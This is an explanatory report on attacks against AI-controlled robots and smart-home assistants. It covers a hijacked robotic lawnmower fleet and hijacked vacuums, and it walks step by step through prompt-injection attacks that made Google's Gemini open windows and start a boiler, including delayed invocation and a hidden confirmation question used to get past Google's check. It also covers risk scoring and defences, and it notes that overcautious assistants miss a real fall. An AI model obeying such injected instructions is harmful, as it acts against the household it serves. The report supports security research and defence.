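# Harms from compromised AI devices and robots in homes and industry: unauthorised actions, reputational loss and risk assessment

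## What a compromised machine can do, and who is harmed

Robots and connected appliances that run on AI now work in homes and factories, and outsiders can sometimes take control of them. These machines move, cut and film, so an intrusion can injure someone or damage property as well as expose data. One example is the Yarbo, a robotic lawnmower that weighs over 200 pounds, carries blades and cameras, and connects to the internet over Wi-Fi and 4G. Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, found that every Yarbo had the same password for its root account, which has full control of the machine's computer. According to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*, Makris gained control of every active Yarbo in the world and could also look up owners' locations, email addresses and Wi-Fi passwords. He reported the problem to the company, which defended the access as a deliberate choice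 for customer support. He then went to a reporter at The Verge, who confirmed the problem.

### Terms

The mower is an example of embodied AI, meaning AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a robot's body or connected appliances. In the survey *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term more narrowly, for systems that learn and that run in a continuous loop from perception through reasoning to action. This excludes a factory arm repeating a fixed program. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, treat the field as an outgrowth of ordinary robotics and concede that the label is partly marketing. The broader definition is more useful for security because learning robots use the same kinds of hardware, control software and networking as older ones, and a weakness in these does not depend on how capable the AI is.

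A compromise happens when an outsider gains control of, or decisive influence over, a system's software, accounts, inputs or model. Inputs count because an outsider who shows a machine misleading text or images may not need to break into it. An unauthorised action is something the system does that neither its owner nor its rightful operator asked for or permitted. The operator is the organisation that deploys or runs the system, such as a car plant that runs robot arms or a maker that runs its devices' cloud service.

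Reputational harm is a loss of trust in a machine's operator or maker. Evidence of it includes lost sales, market value, contracts, insurance or regulatory standing. Bad headlines alone are only weak evidence.

### From instruction to movement

Suppose an owner uses a phone app to tell a household robot to clear the table. The app sends the request to the maker's cloud service, which passes it to the robot. Cameras and other sensors record what is in the room, and an AI model combines their readings with the request to plan the robot's actions. Control software turns the plan into speeds and positions for the motors. The motors move, the sensors measure the result, and the loop starts again. The maker occasionally sends new software through an update channel.

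An outsider can enter at any of these points:

- Sensors accept signals from the surroundings, and an attacker can fake those signals without touching the software. In one example that Feng and colleagues trace, a laser pulse makes a sensor report an obstacle that does not exist, and the machine brakes hard to avoid it.
- The AI model takes in text and images, so text and images can steer it. In a prompt injection, an outsider places them where the model will read them and treat them as instructions. Researchers opened a home's windows in this way, with a calendar invitation that Google's Gemini assistant read. An attacker who can reach the training data has another option, a model backdoor: behaviour hidden in the model during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
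- Control software carries commands from the model to the motors. If it accepts commands from any program on its network, an outsider can set a dangerous speed, and the model plays no part in what follows.
- Motors may respond to radio commands from nearby. The security firm IOActive (2026) examined a powered exoskeleton, a motorised frame that a person wears, and found 177 Bluetooth commands that needed no login. Some of them controlled the motors, and they worked from up to 70 metres away.
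- The cloud account gives remote control to whoever holds valid credentials. Credentials can also open too much: those inside one Shark robot vacuum could command other Shark vacuums, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).
- The update channel can replace the machine's built-in software altogether. IOActive found a window-cleaning robot that installed any new software it received, with no check on who had written it.

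The last kind of weakness dates back to at least 2017, when IOActive found robots that accepted unsigned updates and offered network services without a login.

A compromise at one of these points usually spreads. Feng and colleagues give three examples, which start from a deceived sensor, injected control commands and poisoned training data, and all end in physical harm. These examples show why a well-behaved AI model is not enough. A model that refuses every dangerous request still cannot stop a command that enters below it, in the control software. Filters that look for harmful language can also miss dangerous instructions, because a harmlessly worded instruction can produce a dangerous movement in the wrong surroundings. For example, a robot told to "put the pan on the counter" could injure a child whose hand is there.

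Engineers have traditionally treated safety, which concerns accidents and random faults, separately from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. In a robot, an accident and an attack can look identical from outside. A stray reflection and an attacker's laser can fool the same sensor and cause the same collision. Investigators who examine only the collision may therefore classify an attack as a malfunction, so some attacks could be missing from the public record.

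### Who bears the damage

Perlo and colleagues divide the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social risks. Grouping them by who is harmed shows that the victim is often someone who neither bought the machine nor could have secured it.

The most serious harm is physical injury to people near the machine. A mower's blades can maim a passer-by, and an attacker who controls an exoskeleton's motors can move the wearer's body. Collaborative robots in factories are also a risk because they work beside people without a cage between them. Invasion of privacy is a more common danger. A fixed security camera covers one room from one angle, but a robot can carry its cameras and microphones around the house and record guests and children who haven't consented. A machine that moves or speaks at a stranger's command can also frighten the people who live with it, even if it never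 touches them.

Owners can lose property, privacy and the use of the machine. One Yarbo owner, a retired network architect for Microsoft, had put his mower on a separate guest network with custom filtering. The Verge's reporter was still able to come to his door because the mower had revealed its location. Owners could not permanently change the shared password either, because each software update restored it. An owner can disconnect the machine, but then loses remote features they paid for.

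Operators and makers face stopped production, compensation claims and damage to their reputation. It is unsettled who pays for an injury because, as Perlo and colleagues argue, existing liability rules do not fit highly autonomous machines well. A compromise adds an attacker who may never be identified, in which case the victim's claim falls on some mix of the maker, the operator and the owner. As for reputation, SlashGear suggested that buying from Yarbo might be the biggest mistake its readers could make with a smart mower. Such advice may reduce a company's sales, but the size of any loss cannot be inferred from it.

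A compromised machine can harm people who never go near it. Makris could have added the mowers to a botnet, a group of hijacked devices that an attacker uses together, and the illegal traffic would have appeared to come from the owners' homes. He also located three Yarbo mowers near a crucial power plant, and one of them seems to belong to a nuclear security analyst. The mower's cameras and its connection to the analyst's home network might be useful to a spy, even though a mower poses little threat to the plant itself.

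### How physical effects differ from a data leak

Much of the usual repair work after a digital intrusion returns a system to an earlier state, such as by restoring a backup, cancelling a stolen password or reinstalling the software. People can also reverse some physical effects, by closing an opened window or restarting a halted production line, but they cannot undo an injury. Data leaks also have permanent effects, since nobody can recall a video that strangers have copied. Feng and colleagues treat the ability to recover as a separate requirement from the ability to withstand attack because physical actions are typically irreversible. A heavy machine in motion can also turn a small error into a large one before anybody corrects it.

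The other difference is scale. A fleet is all the devices of one maker that depend on the same cloud service, and one mistake in that service, or one password shared by every device, can expose them all. The Yarbo is one of several examples. Fortune (2026) refers to about 7,000 robot vacuums that a single person could reach, and TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes the same problem in a line of companion robots. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* warns that an attack could also spread without the cloud, through a radio flaw in several walking robots that could let one compromised machine pass the attack to others nearby.

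Data leaks can reach millions of people at once, but an attacker who controls a fleet of robots could also cause the same physical movement in thousands of homes at the same moment. No emergency service has planned for this.

Central control also helps defenders. SharkNinja, which makes Shark vacuums, fixed its flaw on its own servers, so owners did not have to install anything. Flaws in the device itself take longer to fix. Yarbo repaired some weaknesses in its app, but SlashGear reported that the most serious ones, in the mower's built-in software, remained.

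### Impact, likelihood and residual risk

Risk assessors rate a risk by combining its impact, which is how bad the event would be, with its likelihood, which is how readily it could happen. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place.

The likelihood and the impact of an attack on the mower can be reduced separately. If the maker gave each mower its own password, an attacker would have to break into the machines one by one. An attack on any given household would be less likely, and discovering one password would no longer endanger the whole fleet. The impact would still be severe if a stranger started the blades beside a child. A mechanical guard that no software can override would reduce that impact. With both measures in place, somebody could still steal one owner's credentials and drive the mower through a flower bed, a residual risk that most people would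 probably accept.

The likelihood of an attack can also change while the machine stays the same. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs decoy servers that record what attackers try. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. Attempts against the other technologies that AWS monitors rose by around 80%. The median time between AWS switching on a new decoy and the first attempt to exploit AI software on it fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026.

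These decoys imitate servers, not robots, so the figures are not direct evidence about mowers or factory arms. They are relevant to robots whose AI model or cloud service runs on such software, and they suggest that a likelihood score from two years ago needs to be reviewed.

### Flaws, demonstrations and incidents

News reports often use "hacked" for three different things: a flaw, which is a weakness that someone could exploit; a demonstration, in which researchers exploit a flaw under test conditions; and an incident, in which someone exploits a flaw against a real victim.

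A critical flaw in the software of Universal Robots, which makes collaborative robot arms for factories, belongs to the first group. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no public exploitation when the flaw became public, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety*. Makris's work on the Yarbo was a demonstration, but it involved machines and data that belonged to real customers rather than a laboratory.

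The distinction between a flaw, a demonstration and an incident matters mostly for judging likelihood. A flaw makes an attack possible under certain conditions, which may be rare. A demonstration shows that the attack works, at least on the machines and at the distance the researchers tested, but only an incident shows that someone with bad intentions has the skill, the access and a reason to carry it out. The distinction matters much less for judging impact, because a flaw that could lead to a crushed hand deserves attention before anyone has exploited it.

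Publishing a vulnerability can raise the likelihood of an attack by giving attackers a method, or lower it by giving the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly.

Counts that mix incidents with vulnerability disclosures are hard to use. VicOne, a security company, said in July 2026 that it had tracked more than 20 public incidents and vulnerability disclosures in robotics and other physical AI over 18 months. The total does not separate the two, although twenty attacks on victims would be alarming and twenty disclosures would be fairly normal output for security researchers. *openrobotics Vulnerabilities*, a machine-made tally, is more informative. It lists 34 flaws published since 2020 in products of Open Robotics, the organisation behind widely used robot software. An attack method is public for 22 of them, but none appears in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.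 That is weak evidence of safety, because an attack that nobody noticed or reported would not appear there either, but it does show that workable attacks can far outnumber confirmed ones.

### How common the weaknesses are

The broadest recent count comes from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON. On 2 December 2026 it opened a public database that collects known security flaws in robots and drones, and in the AI software that such machines use. Modern Robotics gives the results of the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

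| Records examined | Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,134 assessed records | Attackable over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | 897 | 79.1% |
| 255 robot records | Attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| 255 robot records | Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| 255 robot records | Could have serious physical safety effects, in the group's judgement | 81 | 31.8% |

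The first row covers drones and AI software as well as robots, so it does not mean that outsiders can reach four in five robots. Only 8 of the 1,134 weaknesses required someone to touch the hardware. The remaining 229 presumably require an attacker to already have some access to the machine's software.

An attacker can exploit about two thirds of the recorded robot flaws without a password or a mistake by the user. Many ordinary attacks fail because they need one of these. The share of robot flaws with a confirmed fix is low compared with AI software, where 90% of records had one. Makers may have repaired some of the remaining flaws without saying so, but even a published fix doesn't protect a machine until its owner installs it. The group stresses that its count of 81 flaws with possible safety effects is based on its own analysis, not on proven attacks.

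VicOne helped to build the database. The researchers behind its robotics laboratory also organise the group's "village", a gathering for hackers, according to the group's profile on the hacking-competition site CTFtime, *robotichackingcommunity*. VicOne is a subsidiary of the security company Trend Micro, according to VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions*, and The Robot Report describes its business as helping robot makers and operators to find and manage cyber risks. A company in that trade gains when robots look insecure. The counts of network access are still usable, because outsiders can check them against an open database. The safety judgement needs more care, since the group had to decide for itself what counts as serious.

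A larger problem is that disclosed flaws are concentrated in the robots researchers have examined, so they don't represent robots in general. Alias Robotics, a robot security firm, has had authority since 2020 to register flaws in the public CVE catalogue. It had issued more than 30 entries when it described its work in the CVE Program's *Our CVE Story From Robot Security Research to Managing Robot Vulnerabilities* (2021), most of them for flaws found through its own research. A robot that no researcher has bought and taken apart has no disclosed flaws, but it may be the least secure of all.

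The 65.5% is a share of known robot flaws, so it does not give the chance that a particular household robot is open to attack. Each record describes a flaw, regardless of how many machines have it, so a weakness in a rare laboratory arm counts as much as one that opens 68,000 companion robots. Duplicate records can also distort such counts. In the forum thread *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, about an older catalogue, one reader complained that a single defect had produced up to a hundred separate tickets because many software packages shared it.

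## A calendar invitation that opened windows: Gemini and the smart home

The calendar attack on Google's Gemini assistant shows how an outsider can use a flaw to move objects in someone's home, which counts of flaws do not show. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent a Gemini user a meeting invitation, and the assistant then started a boiler, turned on lights and opened windows. They did not steal a password or break into any device. This was a demonstration in which the researchers attacked only their own Google accounts and surroundings. They reported the attack to Google in February 2025 and published it that August, after Google had added defences.

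The paper also contains a complete risk assessment, with scores before and after countermeasures, and a reader can check most of it by hand.

### From the invitation to the boiler

Gemini can read a user's email and calendar, open apps on an Android phone, and operate lights, heating and other household appliances through the Google Home service. One large language model, the orchestrator, interprets the user's request and assigns parts of the job to agents, which are components with their own tools. For example, the Calendar agent looks up, adds and deletes events, and the Home agent operates devices.

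The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker sends an invitation to the victim's Google account. Its title contains instructions for the assistant. The attacker needs to know the victim's email address and nothing else.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. The Calendar agent fetches them and passes their titles, including the attacker's, to the orchestrator.
3. The attacker's title tells the orchestrator to do nothing yet, and to operate a device once the user replies with an ordinary polite word. Gemini lists the appointments as usual.
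4. The victim says "thanks". The orchestrator takes this as its signal and calls the Home agent, which starts the boiler, turns on the lights or opens the windows.

This is a prompt injection through household data. It works because the language model receives the user's words and the calendar text as one stream, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which words the model should follow as instructions.

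An invitation does not always reach the assistant. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting. They also point out that a spouse, a colleague or a former friend may count as a known sender. An invitation in the calendar has no effect until the assistant retrieves it, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that retrieval is not guaranteed. Users who check their appointments only in the calendar itself do not trigger the attack.

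Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes smart shutters rolling up over four living-room and kitchen windows in a Tel Aviv apartment, which is less dramatic than "opened windows" suggests. Google had already limited Gemini's control of some riskier devices. According to Google's help text, quoted by the programmer Willison (2024), Gemini could not perform some actions on locks, doors, gates, cameras and garage doors. It could control window coverings, heating and power, the kinds of devices used in the demonstration. Willison had expected security researchers to have "a lot of fun" with the feature.

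### Why separating the agents did not stop it

Google had designed the assistant to limit the damage a compromised agent could do. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the Calendar agent could not call the Home agent directly. Each agent also shared only its output, not its working context.

The weakness in this separation was the Calendar agent's output. The agent returns the titles of events, and the attacker had written a malicious instruction into one of them. The orchestrator had to read that title to answer the user's question, so the instruction reached the one component with the authority to start all the others.

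An instruction to open the windows at once would still have failed, because Google's safeguards stopped injected text from immediately starting an unrelated agent. The attack got around this by delaying the Home agent until the user had sent a new message, "thanks". Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had already published this technique, known as delayed invocation.

Nassi and colleagues also used the same method to open a web page that revealed the victim's approximate location and to start a Zoom call that streamed video from the victim's phone. These attacks relied on an agent that opens apps, so they affected only Android users.

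### Scoring the attack

To judge how serious the attacks were, the researchers adapted a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) from ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for road-vehicle cybersecurity. A TARA lists what an attacker could damage and how, scores the impact and likelihood of each threat, and scores them again after countermeasures. In the adapted version, the person at risk is a private individual who uses Gemini for email, appointments and household devices.

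Impact is the worst of four ratings:

| Rating | Safety | Privacy | Financial | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No effect | No effect | No loss | No effect |
| Minor | Slight effect on mental health | Leak of non-sensitive data | Under $100 | Easy to reverse |
| Moderate | Significant effect on mental health, or negligible effect on the home | Approximate location revealed | Under $1,000 | Some effort to reverse |
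| Severe | Effect on the home that could lead to something worse, such as a burglary | Leak of important information, such as appointments | Under $10,000 | Significant effort to reverse |
| Critical | Threat to life | Leak of emails or passwords, or live recording | Over $10,000 | Loss of a capability, such as control of an account |

Using the worst of the four ratings ensures that three low ratings do not obscure a high one. Reputation is not one of the four categories because the assessment concerns users, not Google.

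Likelihood is the mean of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The last two columns give the scores for the windows and the boiler. These scores are the same because the attacks differ only in what they trigger.

| Factor | A score of 3 | A score of 0 | Without countermeasures | With countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or phone | Tools that only specialised attackers own | 3 | 1 |
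| Expertise | Layperson | Group of experts | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | Public information | How Google built the assistant | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | Under a day | Up to a year | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | None | Extensive | 2 | 2 |
| **Mean** | | | **15/6 = 2.5** | **7/6 = 1.17** |

A mean below 0.6 counts as very unlikely, from 0.6 as unlikely, from 1.2 as moderately likely, from 1.8 as likely, and from 2.4 as very likely. The assessor then finds the risk in a matrix:

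| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

Opening the windows has a severe safety impact, because a burglar could climb in, and a critical privacy impact, because somebody could photograph the resident at home. The financial impact is negligible and the operational impact is minor. Combining the highest of these ratings, critical, with a likelihood of 2.5 gives a critical risk. Countermeasures reduce the likelihood to 1.17, which is rated unlikely, and leave a medium residual risk.

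The boiler scores lower, with a moderate safety impact, a negligible privacy impact and a minor operational impact. Its financial impact is also minor, since a resident who is away might not notice that the heating is on for hours or days. Moderate impact at a likelihood of 2.5 gives a high risk, which countermeasures reduce to low.

### The 73% headline

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats they analysed pose a high to critical risk. Sorting their scenarios by risk shows how they reached this figure:

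| Risk without countermeasures | Scenarios | Risk with countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user; opening windows; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email | Medium |
| Very high | Stealing details of meetings; phishing | Medium |
| High | Offensive messages; starting the boiler; switching lights; locating the user | Low |
| Medium | Spam; deleting calendar events; downloading a file | Very low |
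| Low | Disinformation | Very low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) rate high or above. The paper's table has 15 rows because it lists video streaming twice, once for Google Assistant and once for the Gemini mobile app. Counting rows gives 11 of 15, or 73%. The researchers chose which scenarios to include, so neither percentage measures what share of Gemini's weaknesses are dangerous or how likely a user is to be harmed.

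The list also mixes attacks the researchers carried out with others they only described. They took the disinformation scenario from Rehberger's earlier work. They presented the worm as something attackers could build from the email theft, yet it has the same "very likely" score as the boiler attack.

Two of the paper's ratings are inconsistent. In the table, downloading a file has a moderate safety impact but only a minor overall impact. Under the worst-of-four rule, its overall impact would be moderate and its risk high, which would raise the count to 11 of 14 scenarios. Disinformation has a minor safety impact in the text but a negligible one in the table. Using the text's rating would raise its risk from low to medium but would not change the headline figure.

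### How much the scores depend on judgement

The windows are rated critical because of the risk to privacy. The burglary rating alone would make the impact severe and the initial risk very high. What happened in Tel Aviv supports the privacy concern better than the burglary one, since a raised shutter exposes the room but a burglar still has to get through the glass. Even so, the privacy rating seems high. It is the same as the rating for a live video stream from the victim's phone, although someone photographing through an uncovered window would have to be outside at the right moment. The burglary rating would be more convincing for a motorised window that opened.

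The likelihood scores measure how much effort an attack takes. They don't include a success rate or an estimate of how many people would want to try. A burglar may find it easier to break in physically. Nassi and colleagues predicted the fall from 2.5 to 1.17 without building the defences and attacking them. They reasoned that an attacker facing all their countermeasures would need an AI expert's skill, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months.

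Averaging also lets easy factors outweigh one that would stop most attackers. Suppose an attack needs inside knowledge of how Google built the assistant, which scores 0, but is as easy as possible on the other five factors, which score 3 each. The mean is still 15/6 = 2.5, or very likely, even though hardly anybody has that knowledge.

The windows' likelihood scores before and after countermeasures are also both close to a boundary. For the attack to work, a user has to ask Gemini about the calendar, rather than look at it, and then reply with a suitable word. If an assessor scored this interaction 1 instead of 2, the mean would be 2.33 and the initial risk would be very high instead of critical. With countermeasures, the score is 1.17, just below the 1.2 cut-off. One more point on any factor would raise it to 1.33, making the residual risk high instead of medium for the windows and medium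 instead of low for the boiler.

The countermeasures behind the lower score are easier to assess individually:

- Isolation keeps each agent's context away from the other agents.
- Limits on chaining stop the assistant from calling several agents or tools in a row without permission.
- Fixed rules check the text that enters and leaves each agent for signs of an attack.
- A confirmation step asks the user before the assistant acts on data from outside.
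- A comparison test works out what the assistant would do with the outside data and without it, and asks the user if the results differ.

The comparison test targets the cause most directly, because a calendar entry should never change whether the boiler is on. Isolation adds less than its place on the list suggests. The researchers recommend that agents share only their output with the orchestrator, but they report that Gemini already did this and that the attack travelled through that output. The paper also gives every class of threat the same six scores, whichever countermeasures apply. It lists one countermeasure for misuse of a single agent's tools and all five for attacks that start another agent, yet both end at 1.17.

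Despite these problems, the assessment is useful because it shows which assumptions would change the result, so later tests can examine them. Yair's next attack tested several of these assumptions.

### Google's response

Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences and met the researchers in March 2025. In its statement in the paper, Google refers to "theoretical" techniques, although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on its live product. Google still gave the report high priority and thanked the researchers.

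Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five layers of protection:

- Classifiers, which are separate AI models, look for malicious instructions in emails, files and other data and remove them before Gemini answers.
- Additional instructions around the user's request remind the language model to ignore commands that appear inside the data.
- Link filters remove suspicious web addresses.
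- Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
- Notifications tell users when Google has blocked an attack.

The link filters can help prevent data theft and stop attackers from locating the user, but they don't block a command to start a boiler, which contains no link. Protection for household devices depends mainly on the classifiers, the reminders and the confirmation step. Google told the researchers that it had extended confirmation to device control and to actions that cross from one application to another. According to Nassi and colleagues, the five layers were either ineffective or not yet active during their tests.

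Google tested the new defences by rerunning the original attacks and many variations of them. It reported that the defences were robust against those attacks but gave no success rates. In October 2025 it began a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in its AI products. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports that one example of a qualifying flaw is an injected prompt that causes Google Home to unlock a door. The example does not show that anyone has managed to do this.

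### A new route through phone notifications

Yair, who works at the security company SafeBreach, then tested the improved assistant. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that the delayed trigger no longer worked. Gemini refused whenever Yair hid an instruction to open the window once the user later said "yes" or "thanks". But he regained control of the windows, boiler and lights by a different route.

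The new route began with phone notifications, which Gemini can read aloud on Android. Anyone who can message the victim on WhatsApp, Slack or SMS can therefore send text to the assistant. Yair found that Gemini would open the window if it had just asked the user for permission and the user had said yes. He concluded that a security check compares the assistant's last output with the user's reply.

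He then made the assistant ask for permission in a form that the check could read but the user could not hear or understand. The user heard only a harmless question and answered "yes". The check matched that answer to the hidden question, and the windows opened.

Voice assistants are particularly exposed to this because they open the microphone after asking a question, and a driver listening to messages does not look at the screen. Unlike the calendar invitation, Yair's attack also stored a false fact in Gemini's long-term memory, which follows the user's account to other devices, and set up a daily task that read the victim's recent messages.

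This was also a demonstration, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the technique against a real victim. SafeBreach told Google about it on 17 August 2025, the month the researchers presented the calendar attack. Google confirmed on 14 November that better classifiers had stopped it, and users did not have to install anything. SafeBreach waited until June 2026 to publish the details, which SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* attributes to a wish to encourage stronger defences. SafeBreach sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in publicising such attacks, but Google acknowledged the vulnerabilities.

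The defences therefore blocked the original method but not a variation of it. The variation also casts doubt on the lower likelihood score, because Yair worked from outside by trial and error, inferring how the check worked from the assistant's replies. SafeBreach doesn't mention a cluster of processors or inside knowledge of the defences.

A cautious rescoring of the notification attack could give 3 for equipment, 1 for expertise, 3 for the window of opportunity, 2 for knowledge, 0 for preparation time (as if the work took months) and 1 for user interaction. The mean is 10/6 = 1.67, so the attack is moderately likely and the risk for the windows is high. This does not disprove the paper's estimate of medium, because Google never said that it had adopted all five countermeasures, but it shows that the estimate cannot be applied to the defences Google installed in mid-2025.

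In January 2026, TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* reported another attack using calendar invitations, in which the company Miggo Security extracted details of private meetings from Gemini. The attack copied data into a new calendar event and did not operate any devices. Miggo confirmed that the flaw had since been mitigated.

### Measuring the defences

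Google estimates likelihood more directly, by attacking its own systems automatically and counting the successes. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes programs that write an injection, observe the result and try again with a better version. One of these programs has access only to the text that the target produces, much as Yair did.

SecurityWeek reports that attacks that adapted to the defences of Gemini 2.0, an earlier model, succeeded more often in 16 of 24 cases. A test that only replays known attacks can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

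By 2026 Google was running simulated attacks with a defence switched on and then off. Comparing the results measures how much the defence contributes, which a TARA based on judgement cannot do. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, says in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the tests cover applications such as Gmail and Google Docs, and that training has reduced the success rate of attacks. He does not give the rate or mention household devices, so Google's public material provides no measure of how likely an attack on a Gemini user's boiler is. He also writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

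### Alexa+ and other assistants

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a prompt-injection test of Alexa+, the generative version of Amazon's assistant, or of Gemini for Home, Google's version for household speakers. Yair attacked Gemini on Android phones, and his results may not carry over to a speaker that has no messaging apps.

The Alexa research in BGR's *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* dates from 2018 to 2020, before Alexa+ existed. It covers malicious voice apps that could trick users into revealing passwords, and a flaw that could let attackers install or remove such apps. Neither finding shows whether Alexa+ obeys instructions hidden in a calendar. The lack of published attacks on Alexa+ is not evidence that it is safer.

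Tests of experimental assistants suggest that the problem extends beyond Google and written text. *Piggybacking on Perception*, a 2026 study of hidden audio commands, describes a test agent that switched off an anti-theft alarm after receiving a malicious spoken instruction together with a request to turn up the air conditioning.

A home is also full of speech and text that nobody meant as a command. For *PromptShield Home* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues recorded 17 short scenes with a smart speaker, cameras and a television. The assistant should act in only three of them, one of which shows a real fall. In the other 14 it should not, for example because the apparent command comes from the television. The researchers tested nine arrangements of AI models that process images or sound.

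Most of the nine arrangements acted wrongly in at most one of the 14 scenes that called for no action. The least safe, which received automatic transcripts of speech, did so in four. But eight of the nine carried out none of the three justified actions, the ninth carried out one, and all nine missed the fall. An assistant that never did anything would have been right in 14 of the 17 scenes, or 82%, so a product can score well overall and still be useless.

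The test was small and used openly available models instead of Gemini or Alexa+, so its percentages are weak evidence about commercial assistants. But it does show that a defence can have a harmful side effect, because an assistant that ignores every suspicious command may also ignore a person who has fallen. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a dedicated sensor to detect falls and an AI model to filter out false alarms.

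### Confirmation, isolation and undo

A confirmation step protects the user only if the user is asked the same question that the security check evaluates. In Yair's attack, the language model wrote the question, so the attacker could influence its wording. A fixed program could instead display the device's name and the action on the phone's screen, where injected text could not change them. The user would then have to look at the screen, which removes much of the convenience of a voice assistant and is unsafe while driving. More simply, the assistant could refuse voice requests for certain actions, such as opening a window, whenever it has just read a message from outside.

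Isolation works best when it limits what the assistant can reach. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), the developers tried to use their agent's commands to enter restricted parts of the system it ran on, but failed. Isolation protects the rest of the system, but an agent with permission to control the lights can still switch them at the wrong moment. Users can reduce the permissions themselves by disconnecting Google Home from Gemini, stopping Gemini from reading notifications, or accepting calendar invitations only from known senders. Nassi and colleagues encourage such limits but do not rely on them, because most users are not security experts and may not know what they have allowed.

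Warnings have a similar weakness. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini may warn the user about suspicious content and leave some or all of it out of its answer. It can only do this for content it recognises as suspicious.

If an attack gets through, the user needs to know what the assistant has done and how to reverse it. Nassi and colleagues recommend a notice after every action, with a button to undo it. They also suggest a countdown with a cancel button before the action starts. They left both out of the residual risk score, because an undo button does not prevent the attack and a countdown makes the user responsible for stopping it. Both are still useful for a boiler, which does little harm in the minutes before somebody turns it off, but much less useful for a window that opens while the resident is asleep or away.

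## Home robots controlled through the maker's servers: vacuums and a companion toy

The Gemini attacks reached one household at a time and depended on the victim's unwitting help. Breaking into a robot through its maker's cloud service requires no such help, and one weakness in that service can expose the whole fleet. Between 2024 and 2026, outsiders gained access to vacuum cleaners made by Ecovacs, DJI and SharkNinja, and to a talking toy made by the Chinese company Energize Lab. Only the Ecovacs case has known victims. The other three were demonstrations, although they involved real customers' data or machines.

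### How one credential opens many homes

A connected vacuum keeps a connection open to its maker's server so that it can report what it is doing and receive commands. Each message carries a topic, which is a label used to route it. The vacuum subscribes to the topic for its own commands and publishes its reports under another.

The server should make two checks before it passes anything on. Authentication checks that a device or user is genuine, using a credential such as a password, a token (a string of characters that serves as proof of identity) or a certificate (a digital identity document stored in the device). Authorisation checks which machines the holder of that credential may command. The DJI and Shark services handled authentication properly but failed at authorisation, so someone with a genuine credential could command other people's machines.

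An attacker can get a genuine credential by buying one vacuum. A stronger password would not help, because the attack does not use the victim's password. Encrypting messages on their way to and from the server would not help either, because the server itself sends them to the wrong person.

The fault also means an attack takes much less work per victim. Suppose somebody spends 200 hours working out how a vacuum communicates with its server. Few people would do that to see into one stranger's living room, but if the same work gives access to 7,000 homes, it comes to less than two minutes for each. This is easy to miss in a risk assessment that covers one household at a time, as the Gemini assessment did.

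### The Ecovacs attacks of 2024

In May 2024, strangers took control of several Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in the United States. ABC News in Australia published interviews with owners that October. The Verge's *Hackers took over robovacs to chase pets and yell slurs* (2024) describes attacks in several cities.

Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard fragments of what might have been a voice coming from his vacuum. According to Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024), he opened the Ecovacs app and saw that someone outside his household was watching the live camera feed and using the remote control. He took it for a glitch and restarted the vacuum. PC Gamer reports that he also changed his password, but the vacuum came back on and shouted racist obscenities. He switched it off and moved it to the garage. He told ABC he had thought of the camera catching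 his children undressed.

On the same day, the attackers used another Deebot X2 to chase a dog around a home in Los Angeles while shouting abuse through its speaker. Five days later, they shouted racial slurs through one in El Paso until its owners unplugged it. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* adds that ABC could not determine how many vacuums the attackers had reached. ABC had earlier taken over an Ecovacs robot itself using Bluetooth, which works only from nearby. Attacks in three cities far apart within a week suggest that the attackers connected over the internet.

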